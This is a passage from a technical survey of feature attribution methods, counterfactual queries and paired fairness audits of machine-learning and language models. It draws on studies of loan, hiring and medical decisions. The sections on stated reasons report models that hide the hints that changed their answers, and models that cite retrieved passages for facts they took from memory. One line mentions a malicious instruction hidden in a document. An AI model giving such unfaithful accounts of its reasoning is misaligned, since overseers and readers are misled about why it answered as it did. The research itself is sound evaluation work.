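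These results concern what can be concluded with certainty, but an analyst may accept a conclusion that is probably right. Suppose 80% of the models an analyst meets are straight lines with a slope of 1 or −1, and the other 20% are g or its mirror image. Treating the sign of the score as the direction of the effect is then right 80% of the time, although its worst-case accuracy is zero. But the analyst has to get the 80% figure from something other than the scores. Günther and colleagues leave such high-probability conclusions to future work.

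A score can also provide a guarantee when combined with knowledge about the model. If the slope of a one-feature model changes by at most β per unit of x, a score of 1 over a distance of 1 means that the slope at the input is at least 1 − β/2. With β = 1, the slope is at least 0.5, so a small enough increase in x must raise the output. No such limit holds for the function g, because its slope drops by 4 at a single point. For a deep network, the limit may be too loose to be useful. The ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier in Srinivas and colleagues' study had an average curvature of 271, so its gradient could change completely when the image moves by about 1/271, or 0.004.

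So the theorems show that attribution scores need support from further evidence about the model, not that the scores are usually wrong. Günther and colleagues regard attributions as useful heuristics for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm, but not as a sufficient basis for high-stakes conclusions. Their framework covers only tabular data. Correlated features cause a further problem for rankings, which *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses in another theorem.

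### Can a feature with low scores be discarded?

Scientists often average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and drop the features with the lowest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can fail even if the dropped feature scores zero for every record. Their example uses data arranged in a ring, but a smaller example can be worked out by hand.

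Take two features with values from 1 to 4. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁ or the next number, with 1 following 4, and all eight such pairs are equally common. The model's output depends on whether x₁ is odd and on whether the pair occurs in the data:

| | x₁ odd | x₁ even |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that occur in the data | −1 | 1 |
| Pairs that never occur | 3 | −3 |

In real records, x₁ determines the output, and x₂ alone doesn't help predict it. But SHAP with marginal replacement also runs the model on pairs of values that never occur together. For a record with an odd x₁, adding x₁ first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, the average of −1, −1, 3 and 3. Adding x₁ after x₂ lowers it from 0 to −1. These two effects average to zero. When x₁ is even, both effects change sign and still average to zero. SHAP therefore gives x₁ a score of zero for every record and assigns all the credit to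 x₂.

The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently before calculating SHAP values. Half of the shuffled records then pair values that never occur together. On those records x₁ scores 2 or −2, which raises its average absolute score from 0 to 1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a small average absolute score over shuffled data justifies discarding a feature. The guarantee also covers Kernel SHAP, however poorly it approximates the exact values. With shuffling, discarding low-scoring features is therefore one of the few common uses of attributions that theory supports.

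### Querying the model directly

An analyst who knows which change matters can make that change to the input and run the model again. For example, one query shows whether paying off $5,000 of debt would change a particular decision, regardless of how the model behaves on other inputs.

Questions about a range of changes need more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for repeated querying, though it can take about 20,000 queries. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, apply the idea to loan refusals:

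responsiveness of a feature = share of the allowed changes to that feature that lead to approval

In one of their invented examples, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused. Cutting the number of loans to two or zero would lead to approval, but cutting it to one would not. Two of the three possible reductions work, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Having a guarantor scores 1 because finding one would always lead to approval. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

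An analyst can sample the possible changes when there are too many to try. Cheon and colleagues used 500 samples per feature in one experiment. If at least 1% of the allowed changes worked, the chance of missing them all would be at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

Lenders commonly send rejected applicants a list of the four features with the highest attributions. For a logistic regression model trained on home-equity credit data from the company FICO, 77.3% of the lists based on SHAP and 92.7% of those based on LIME contained no feature whose change alone could reverse the refusal.

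Much of this was unavoidable. No possible change would have helped 22.2% of the rejected applicants, and another 36.8% needed to change at least two features together. Changing a single feature could have helped the remaining 41.0%, and SHAP listed such a feature for just over half of them. Excluding features that nobody can change, such as age, raised this share to nearly three-quarters. The class score of a logistic regression is linear, so the nonlinearity behind the impossibility theorem cannot explain these failures. How much a feature contributed to a refusal is a different quantity from how much changing it could help reverse the refusal.

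Naming a feature that an applicant could change to get a loan may not be enough either. With a more complex model and another dataset, one applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 could get a loan only by earning at least $581 less. Another, who was using 99% of the available credit, could get one by reducing this to 66% but not to 55%. A letter that listed only "income" or "credit utilisation" would probably lead both applicants to make the wrong change.

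Direct querying has limits too. The responsiveness score depends on which changes the analyst allows, and in its basic form it counts easy and difficult changes equally. The analyst must also start with a specific question. When an image has 50,176 pixels and the analyst does not know which ones affect the network's output, an attribution map is a reasonable way to find candidates, which the analyst can then test by changing them.

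### Which output should the scores explain?

Even a direct query can mislead if it measures the wrong output, because class scores can change without affecting any prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret, in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this in one line. Adding the same function of the input, h(x), to every class score z gives class c a probability of

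e^(z_c + h) / (sum over k of e^(z_k + h)) = (e^h · e^(z_c)) / (e^h · sum over k of e^(z_k)) = p_c

The gradient of the class score, however, changes from ∇z_c to ∇z_c + ∇h, which can be anything because h can be any function.

The loan model can be written with two class scores, one for "approve" and a constant 0 for "refuse". Adding 2.0 · debt to both gives

approve = 1.2 · income + 0.1 · postcode

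refuse = 2.0 · debt

Every applicant has the same probability of approval as before. But the derivative of the "approve" score with respect to debt has changed from −2.0 to 0, and debt's contribution to that score from −1.0 to 0. Doubling an applicant's debt would also leave the "approve" score unchanged. The analyst would conclude that the model ignored debt, although debt can still decide the outcome.

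The probability, its logarithm and the difference between two class scores are safer for explaining a decision, because h cancels out of all three. But their gradients are still not reliable for larger changes to the input. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding ε · sin(mx) to the training loss, which is minus the logarithm of a given class's probability. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, this changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10.

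Class-score gradients often highlight sensible parts of an image, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a class score also acts as a rough model of what images of that class look like, with more typical images getting higher scores. The gradient would then point towards a more typical image. To test this, they trained a CIFAR-100 network to make its class scores a better model of the images. Its gradients were clearer than an ordinary network's, but its accuracy was lower (72.2% compared with 78.0%). Another network, trained to make its scores a worse model of the images, had noisier gradients.

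A further test used each network's gradients to choose unimportant pixels to remove from the ordinary network's input images. The ordinary network stayed more accurate when the pixels were chosen using gradients from the network with the better image model than when they were chosen using its own. The other network's gradients seem unlikely to reveal more about the ordinary network's calculations than its own gradients do. A more likely explanation is that the clearer maps contain more information about the images. A convincing class-score map may therefore show what a typical cat looks like to the network, rather than what made it choose "cat" over "dog".

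## How well do these methods explain language models?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Sensitivity analysis is harder for text than for images. An analyst can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can't make "dog" slightly more like "cat" and still have a word. Deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical or reverse its meaning, as when "not" disappears from "you are not allowed to use commas". Prompts can also be long. The agent tasks in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* average 12,374 tokens, so deleting each token in turn would take over 12,000 runs to explain one word of output. And since the output is usually a passage, the analyst has to choose which part to explain.

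### One score per token

The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change by small amounts. The possible next tokens are the model's classes, so an analyst can differentiate the class score of the token it chose with respect to every number in every embedding. An embedding may contain thousands of numbers, and the analyst has to combine their derivatives into one score. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, describe two common ways:

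gradient norm = sum of the absolute values of the token's derivatives

gradient times embedding = sum of (each derivative × the matching number in the embedding)

Suppose the embedding of "dog" is (0.5, −1.0) and the derivatives of the output with respect to its two components are (0.4, 0.3). The L1 norm of the gradient is 0.7, but gradient times embedding is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The norm shows that the output is noticeably sensitive to changes in this embedding, although many such changes lead to points that represent no word. The product estimates the embedding's contribution relative to an embedding of zeros, which also represents no word.

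Integrated gradients also works on embeddings, and it can detect influence even where small changes to the input barely change the output. The analyst uses a blank input made of zeros or mask tokens as the baseline, then adds up the attributions of all the numbers in a token's embedding.

In *GRAINS*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) compared gradient methods by using them to improve a model's answers. They took 50 examples from each of three multiple-choice tests, covering truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a supplied text. In each example, they masked the three tokens that most favoured the better answer and, separately, the three that most favoured the worse one. They used the resulting changes in the model's activations to compute a correction, which they added to the activations on new questions. The table gives the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B.

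| How the researchers chose the tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 50.1% |
| At random | 52.8% |
| Plain gradients | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 59.8% |

Integrated gradients did best on average, although SmoothGrad did slightly better on faithfulness to a supplied text. Using random tokens still produced more than a quarter of the improvement. The experiment tests how useful the scores are for computing this correction, which is only indirect evidence of how faithful they are. Nguyen and colleagues also used only five steps along the path for text, far fewer than accurate attributions usually need. Five may be enough to pick out three important tokens, but the individual scores are probably rough.

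In models that take both images and text, the same method can rank image patches and words together. On a safety test with images, patches made up more than 80% of the top-ranked tokens in 26% of examples and less than 20% in 31% of examples. Corrections based on both kinds of token averaged 53.6% accuracy over two models, compared with 51.4% for patches alone and 50.4% for words alone. Nguyen and colleagues compared the gradient methods only on text, so these results do not show which is best for models that process images.

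### Why this word and not another?

Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times embedding usually gives the highest score to the last word, "from". That is reasonable, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it does not explain why the verb was "barking". Yin and Neubig therefore explain the difference between the class scores of the chosen token and an alternative, which they call the foil:

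contrastive score of a token = (gradient of (chosen token's score − foil's score)) · embedding

The table uses invented numbers to show the effect.

| Word | Score for "barking" | Score for "crying" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| from | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

"From" supports both verbs about equally, so most of its score cancels and "dog" stands out. Yin and Neubig found that "stop" mattered instead when the foil was "walking", because people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

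Deletion can also be made contrastive by measuring how much removing a word lowers the chosen token's score and subtracting how much it lowers the foil's. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) adapts Kernel SHAP by computing a list of attributions for each of the two tokens, scaling both lists to the same overall magnitude and subtracting one from the other. Because of the scaling, the results no longer add up to the change in the difference between the two scores.

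Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive scores highlight the words that determine correct grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the reason for "themselves" rather than "herself". Across 12 types of sentence and two models, contrastive scores generally matched the grammatical evidence better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones. The advantage tended to be larger when the evidence was further from the predicted word. This tests plausibility, though, since a model might choose the right pronoun for some other reason.

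Ten graduate students also tried to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient times embedding and 65.6% with its contrastive version. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, their accuracy was 48.3% without an explanation and 52.3% with a contrastive one, compared with 50% for random guessing. The explanations therefore did little to help the students predict the model's mistakes, which is where developers most need explanations.

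### Explaining failures on benchmarks

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* applied the idea to 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks. Four other language models proposed the first token at which each answer went wrong, and people checked each token that at least two of the models proposed. The researchers then looked for a replacement token that would lead to a correct answer. The wrong token's class score also had to exceed the replacement's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely.

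Only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the test, met all the conditions. For instruction following and agent tasks, the researchers excluded about two-thirds of failures because they could not find a suitable replacement. Many mistakes may not be reducible to a single word, and for those it is unclear what contrastive attribution should explain.

For the remaining failures, the researchers used AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers, to divide the difference between the two class scores among the tokens of the prompt. In one case, a user asked for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted strongly against a comma, but it did so only in a larger model.

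The attributions contained a visible clue in 34 of 57 failures from three of the tests. The researchers could explain some of the other 23 by tracing relevance from layer to layer, but many mathematical errors remained unexplained. For example, after writing that 1.0175²⁰ is approximately 1.4, a model chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The mistake lies in a calculation inside the model, so a score for each word of the prompt is unlikely to reveal it.

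The count of 34 also depends on judgement. Two people sorted the failures by whether and how the attributions explained them, and at first agreed on 71% of the instruction-following cases, 50% of the mathematical ones and 47% of the coding ones. After they discussed the categories, agreement on coding rose to 88%. The choice of foil seems to matter less. In 12 cases, the researchers tried three other replacement tokens, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring words stayed the same.

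Researchers compared AttnLRP with plain gradients on 60 failures by masking tokens in order of their scores until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. AttnLRP needed 1.7 tokens on average and always succeeded, while plain gradients needed 3.7 and failed in 3.3% of cases. For the itinerary, plain gradients gave their highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". The researchers did not report how many tokens they would have had to mask at random. Also, a model that stops preferring one wrong token may still choose another.

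### Adding second derivatives

Pramanik and colleagues designed Hessian-enhanced token attribution (HETA) to find influence that gradients miss. It scores each token i in the input as

attribution of i = M · (0.5 · S + 0.5 · I)

- M estimates how much information flows from token i to the prediction, based on attention weights and the size of what each attention head passes on.
- S measures how strongly the second derivatives respond to changes in the token's embedding.
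- I measures how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens change when the analyst masks token i.

For 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, the full matrix of second derivatives would have about 4.4 trillion entries, far too many to compute. The method instead multiplies the matrix by random lists of 1s and −1s, which doesn't require writing it out. All three parts of HETA are zero or positive, so it cannot show whether a word made the prediction more or less likely. HETA can also miss a real effect, because a token with an M of zero scores zero however much masking it changes the output. Pramanik and colleagues themselves argue that attention weights are unreliable evidence of influence.

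HETA was tested on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. One measure, Soft-NC, records how much the output probabilities change when the input is perturbed according to the attributions. On a task that requires the model to connect related words across distracting sentences, HETA scored 10.3 with GPT-J, and the best of nine other methods scored 2.05. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 9.9 and 1.55.

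Those are large margins, but the comparison favours HETA because its term I already measures how the output changes when a token is masked. A second test joined an irrelevant story to a science passage containing the answer to a question, and gave credit for attributions to the relevant words in the passage. GPT-4o and GPT-5 labelled these words, although Pramanik and colleagues sometimes describe the labels as human annotations. Each score is the share of attribution on the science passage minus the share on the story, so it cannot exceed 1, but HETA's reported scores range from 4.25 to 5.10. Until someone explains these scores, the second test is not good evidence for HETA.

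HETA also needs more time and memory than simpler methods. For the largest model, the researchers computed second derivatives in only the last six layers.

### Deleting sentences

Many language models answer questions from supplied documents, and a user may want to know which sentences led to a particular statement. Deleting whole sentences usually leaves grammatical text, although a later "she" may lose the name it refers to. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use a method similar to LIME:

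1. Choose a statement in the answer, and keep the question and everything the model wrote before that statement.
2. Delete a random half of the document's sentences, on average, and compute the probability p that the model would write the same statement.
3. Repeat this, usually 32 to 256 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts log(p / (1 − p)) from which sentences were present.

The logarithm converts p, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number of any size, which suits a linear model better. The fit minimises

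sum over copies of (log(p / (1 − p)) − prediction)² + λ · (sum of the absolute weights)

and each sentence's weight is its attribution. The last term pushes most weights to zero. This is reasonable because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences, whereas deleting each sentence separately would take 98.

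Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, it matched or outperformed gradient norms, average attention weights and one-at-a-time deletion at predicting the effects of further deletions. When a malicious instruction hidden in a document had changed the answer, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

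Thirty-two extra runs for every statement are still expensive. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore do the deletions in advance. Their method, AT2, adds up the attention that a model pays to each sentence, with a separate weight for each attention head:

attribution of a sentence = sum over heads of (head's weight × attention from the statement to the sentence)

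Learning AT2's weights for the attention heads took 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, or 64,000 runs of the model. Explaining a new statement then takes less than half as long as one run. AT2 did about as well as fitting a new linear model with many deletions, and better than gradient norms. It worked even for a model on which a simple average of the attention weights did badly, which suggests that attention is informative if one knows which heads to use. Unlike ContextCite, AT2 requires access to the attention weights or the internal states that produce them.

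### Did the answer come from the document?

A model may get a fact from the document or from its training. In principle, ContextCite should distinguish the two, since a statement from memory should not depend on any sentence in the document. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested which source models used by changing a number, usually a date, wherever it appeared in the retrieved passages. It attributed answers with the false value to the passages and answers with the original value to memory. Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory.

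On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ContextCite was near chance at distinguishing answers drawn from the passages from answers drawn from memory. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random answer of one kind above a random answer of the other, was 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. Deleting one passage at a time scored 0.541. The ContextCite estimate is rough because only 35 of this model's answers came from memory. Still, there is a convincing explanation for the result: memory acts as a redundant source that no deletion can remove. If a date is already in the model's memory, deleting the passage that contains it has little effect, even if the model took the date from that passage.

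Another approach compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages. Its average AUROC was 0.79, but it mostly detects which answers the model could give without the passages. Of 220 such answers from the Qwen model, 191 still followed the altered passage.

For the same model, the share of answers from memory rose with the size of the change, from 4.6% when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years to 8.2% for 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. A model may well read a passage and reject an absurd date in it, so some of these answers may not show that it ignored the passage. In an early version, the researchers forgot to change the passages' titles. A model could then take the correct year from a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to answer from memory. This mistake roughly doubled the measured rates.

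### Testing a model's stated reasons

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and an analyst can test those explanations by changing the prompt. The analyst asks the same question with and without a cue such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C more often than chance variation would explain, the cue influenced the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

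*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A for new questions, but justified their choices without mentioning the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of test on models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

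These tests need only the model's text, so outsiders can run them on commercial models whose providers do not release gradients or probabilities. Leaving out the cue is good evidence that an explanation is incomplete, but the explanation may still be partly true. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to examine C more closely and find a sound argument for it. An explanation that mentions the cue may still omit other influences that the analyst did not think to test.

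A citation is a simpler kind of stated reason that tells the reader where a claim came from. The four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested gave citations for 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about the same as for answers from the passages. The cited passages could not have supplied the answers from memory, because the researchers had removed the original value from them. In ordinary use, the passage would usually agree with the answer, so a reader who checked it would find nothing wrong.

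The largest Qwen model revealed the conflict in 26% of its cases, giving both the altered value and the one it had memorized, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version did this only once.

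## Does changing a person's race or sex in the input reveal unfair treatment?

A paired test checks for discrimination by changing only a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, in an application and comparing the model's outputs for the two versions. Tests with hints use the same method, changing one detail of a prompt and checking whether the model's answer changes. If the application doesn't state the characteristic, the tester can change a detail that suggests it, usually the applicant's name.

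The method comes from experiments on human employers, in which researchers send out fictitious applications under different names and count the replies. Software is easier to test because a tester can submit the same application twice, changing only race or sex, without arousing suspicion. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) defines a program as fair with respect to race if changing an applicant's race never changes the output. It measures discrimination as the share of inputs for which changing race does change the output.

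A changed decision shows that the model depends on the characteristic for that applicant. That dependence is not always unfair. There may be a good medical reason for a model to use a patient's sex, for example, and Galhotra and colleagues leave it to the people responsible for a program to decide which differences are acceptable. A model can pass the test and still be unfair, for example by relying on a proxy for race or sex.

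### Why not use the gradient?

Suppose a model records sex as s, which is 0 for women and 1 for men. The derivative with respect to s measures the effect of a slight change in s, but as with postcode in the loan model, no real applicant could differ by such a small amount. The training data contain only the values 0 and 1 for s, so they don't determine what the model does in between. The table shows three terms that a model's score might include.

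| Term | Derivative at s = 0 | Derivative at s = 1 | Effect of switching s from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s² | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| s − s² | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If a model codes sex as s, with 0 for women and 1 for men, the terms s and s² have the same effect on every real applicant. But the derivative of s² is zero for women, which wrongly suggests that sex doesn't matter for them. The term s − s² is zero for every applicant, yet its derivative is not zero for either sex. Integrated gradients along the line from 0 to 1 would give the correct effect, but running the model on both values gives the same result with less work.

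If a characteristic has more than two values, the tester can try them all. With two sexes and five racial categories, each application has ten versions.

### Searching for pairs that a model treats differently

Testing only existing applications may miss future applicants whom the model would treat differently, but nobody can test every possible applicant. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) uses datasets that allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ different inputs. At a million inputs per second, testing every input for the largest dataset would take about 130 years.

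Galhotra and colleagues' tool, Themis, samples inputs at random. This is a sensible way to estimate how often decisions change, but it finds few examples if they are rare. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, search for examples with the help of gradients. Their method, ADF, always switches the protected characteristic completely and uses gradients only to decide how to change the other features:

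1. Take a person from the data and try every other value of the protected characteristic. If the decision changes, record the pair.
2. Otherwise, keep the version whose output differs most from the original's.
3. Compute the gradient for both versions and select the features for which the two gradients have the same sign.
4. Move those features one step in the direction that pushes both versions towards a different decision, and make the same change to both.
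5. Repeat until the two decisions differ or the search reaches its limit.

Suppose the loan model used sex instead of postcode, with the same weight of 0.1, and approved everyone with a score above 0. An applicant with an income of 1.0 and a debt of 0.5 scores 0.2 as a woman and 0.3 as a man, so the model approves both. The gradient shows that more debt lowers both scores. If the search adds $6,250 of debt, the scores become −0.05 and 0.05, and the model approves the applicant only as a man.

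ADF then searches for more pairs close to the ones it has found. Here it is more likely to change features with small gradients, so that the two decisions stay different. On tabular data, it found about 25 times as many discriminatory examples as earlier methods in the same time. Retraining the models on these examples reduced discrimination by 57% on average.

*NeuronFair* (2021) points out that gradient-guided search can fail when gradients vanish, and that small gradients lead to many nearly identical pairs. *MAFT* (2024) estimates the gradient from the model's outputs alone, without access to its internals, and reports that the estimate guides the search well enough.

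A search may create unrealistic people. In Zhang and colleagues' example from census data, a person's missing native country was recorded as 100. The search lowered this code, then capped it at 39, the highest valid code, which gave the person an arbitrary nationality. In an example with Wikipedia comments, the search replaced "Jews" with "Gypsies" as a supposed synonym, although both words name ethnic groups. *Latent Imitator* (2023) tries to avoid such cases by searching among records produced by a network trained to imitate real ones.

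Switching the protected characteristic can create an impossible person, such as a woman whose record lists her as a husband. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) therefore also updates the features that depend on the characteristic. Du and Chen let the two people being compared also differ in one related feature, such as marital status when the protected characteristic is age. Their method improved existing searches in 93% of 1,296 tests. However, when a pair differs in both age and marital status, a changed decision doesn't show which of them the model responded to.

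A successful search shows that unequal treatment is possible, not that it is common. In the loan example, the model treats men and women differently only if a woman's score falls between −0.1 and 0. A search can keep generating people in that range even if hardly any real applicants fall within it. To measure how often unequal treatment occurs, the tester needs a sample of realistic applications.

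### What the results of a paired test measure

Suppose a tester submits 1,000 applications to a model, each under two names, with these results:

| | Accepted under the second name | Rejected under the second name |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted under the first name | 500 | 60 |
| Rejected under the first name | 40 | 400 |

The model accepts 56.0% of applications under the first name and 54.0% under the second, an average advantage of 2 percentage points for the first name. But the decision differed between the two runs for 100 applications, or 10%, with 60 accepted only under the first name and 40 only under the second.

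McNemar's test checks whether the advantage could be due to chance. It uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. If neither name had an advantage, each of these would be equally likely to favour either name, like a coin toss. With b changes in favour of one name and c in favour of the other,

statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 40)² / 100 = 4

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046, the probability of a split at least this uneven if neither name had an advantage. Many researchers would call the result significant because the p-value is below 0.05, but the evidence is borderline. A common correction subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which lowers the statistic to 3.61 and raises the p-value to 0.057.

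The test does not measure the 10%. If the changes had split evenly between the two directions, the net gap and the statistic would both be zero, but just as many decisions would have changed. Galhotra and colleagues give an extreme example with invented races. A bank lends to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the richest 30% of green ones. The approval rates are equal, but changing an applicant's colour would change the decision 42% of the time (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3).

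However, if the bank's program makes a new random choice each time, running it again on the same purple applicant would also change the decision 42% of the time. Language models also often give different answers to an identical prompt. A tester needs to know how often the output changes when the input stays the same, a rate called the noise floor, to interpret the share of changed decisions.

In a medical audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) measured how often decisions changed through randomness alone. One model, ministral-3, changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.1% of cases when they repeated the same prompt with a different random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. Changing both the seed and the patient's race or sex changed 18.8% of decisions. Reporting only the second figure would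 have greatly exaggerated the effect of race or sex.

### Recent audits of language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applications each, for 6,006 real entry-level job postings. The two candidates in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to whether that candidate should get a phone interview.

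GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. The net gap was 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points in a large experiment on human employers. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex differences favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

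Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well caused it. The later results are fairly consistent, but the study included only one older model and did not test the cause. The gap in favour of Black names also varied among later models. It was 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.16 for the larger Llama 3.3 70B, released a few months later. Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision in 15% of pairs, five times its net gap.

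Names can also affect a decision indirectly if an employer uses a language model to summarise résumés before a person or another model judges the candidates. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write 982,656 summaries of synthetic résumés, varying the name on each résumé among eight that represented men and women from four racial groups. Each summary had three factual sentences and one that assessed how well the candidate suited the job.

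The factual sentences stayed much the same whatever the name. The assessment occasionally changed a lot, especially with the three open models. For one applicant for chief executive, the assessment described "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's, which makes the same experience sound more like an achievement.

Two models then rated the candidates' fit for the job from 1 to 10. Nghiem and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of names for each résumé and counted how often one name scored at least 6 and the other did not. If k of the eight names reach that score, the share of pairs with different decisions is k(8 − k)/28. The table gives the averages for summaries written by Gemma.

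| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé itself | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the assessment sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the résumés, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When they read only the assessments, more decisions changed, but the differences between groups disappeared or became negligible, so an audit that measured only the net gap would have found almost nothing wrong.

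Much of this instability may have little to do with race or sex. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name greatly changed the wording of the assessment, the wording also changed greatly when the researchers reran the model without changing the name. New names seem mostly to change assessments that were already unstable. Rerunning the model with the same name is therefore an easy way to find résumés that need a human reader.

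Young and Matthews audited 17 models in 24 configurations, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models rated patients' pain and decided whether to give opioids in 56 case descriptions, 50 of them written by a clinician. The researchers stated the patient's race and sex or signalled them with a name, then compared the models' answers for each identity with those for a White man.

None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the clinician's cases, the average pain rating differed by at most 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The opioid results were less precise, and for some comparisons the researchers could not rule out a difference of about 16 percentage points in how often patients received an opioid or a high dose. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity, since the share of responses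 giving a White man the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. The study was exploratory, so the researchers had not committed to its analyses in advance.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, specified their main test before collecting data. They sent five recent models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients. They started from an earlier study of charitable aid, in which models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side.

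That reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction, and switching between ratings and rankings did not detectably change how the models treated each group. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by an estimated 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, but the data were too imprecise to show that order mattered more.

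These findings conflict less than they appear to. Vohra and Ravikiran tested no model from 2023, and they estimated the gap in job interview decisions at 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error that excludes gaps much above 0.5. But both hiring audits tested Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by a statistically significant 1.04 points, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran found only a slight advantage in its ratings, which could have been due to chance. The design of the audits must account for at least some of this difference.

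### What does a name tell the model?

A name can suggest a person's income, education or citizenship as well as race and sex, so a model that responds to a name may be responding to any of these. An audit that uses few names may also pick up the effect of a single name. Young and Matthews found that one model, gemma3, rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men, for whom they used two names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. The other patients' ratings were on average 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's, so almost all of the apparent difference between groups came from one name.

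Adding more signs of identity makes the intended group clearer but introduces other differences. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, for men and women in six racial or ethnic groups. Besides names and pronouns, the versions included stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men than for women, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

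For 300 of the résumés, Keita and colleagues also paired male names with female descriptions and female names with male descriptions, to separate the effect of the name from that of the description. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate when four of the models acted as ordinary recruiters.

| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
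| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% | 1.03% | 0.62% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% |

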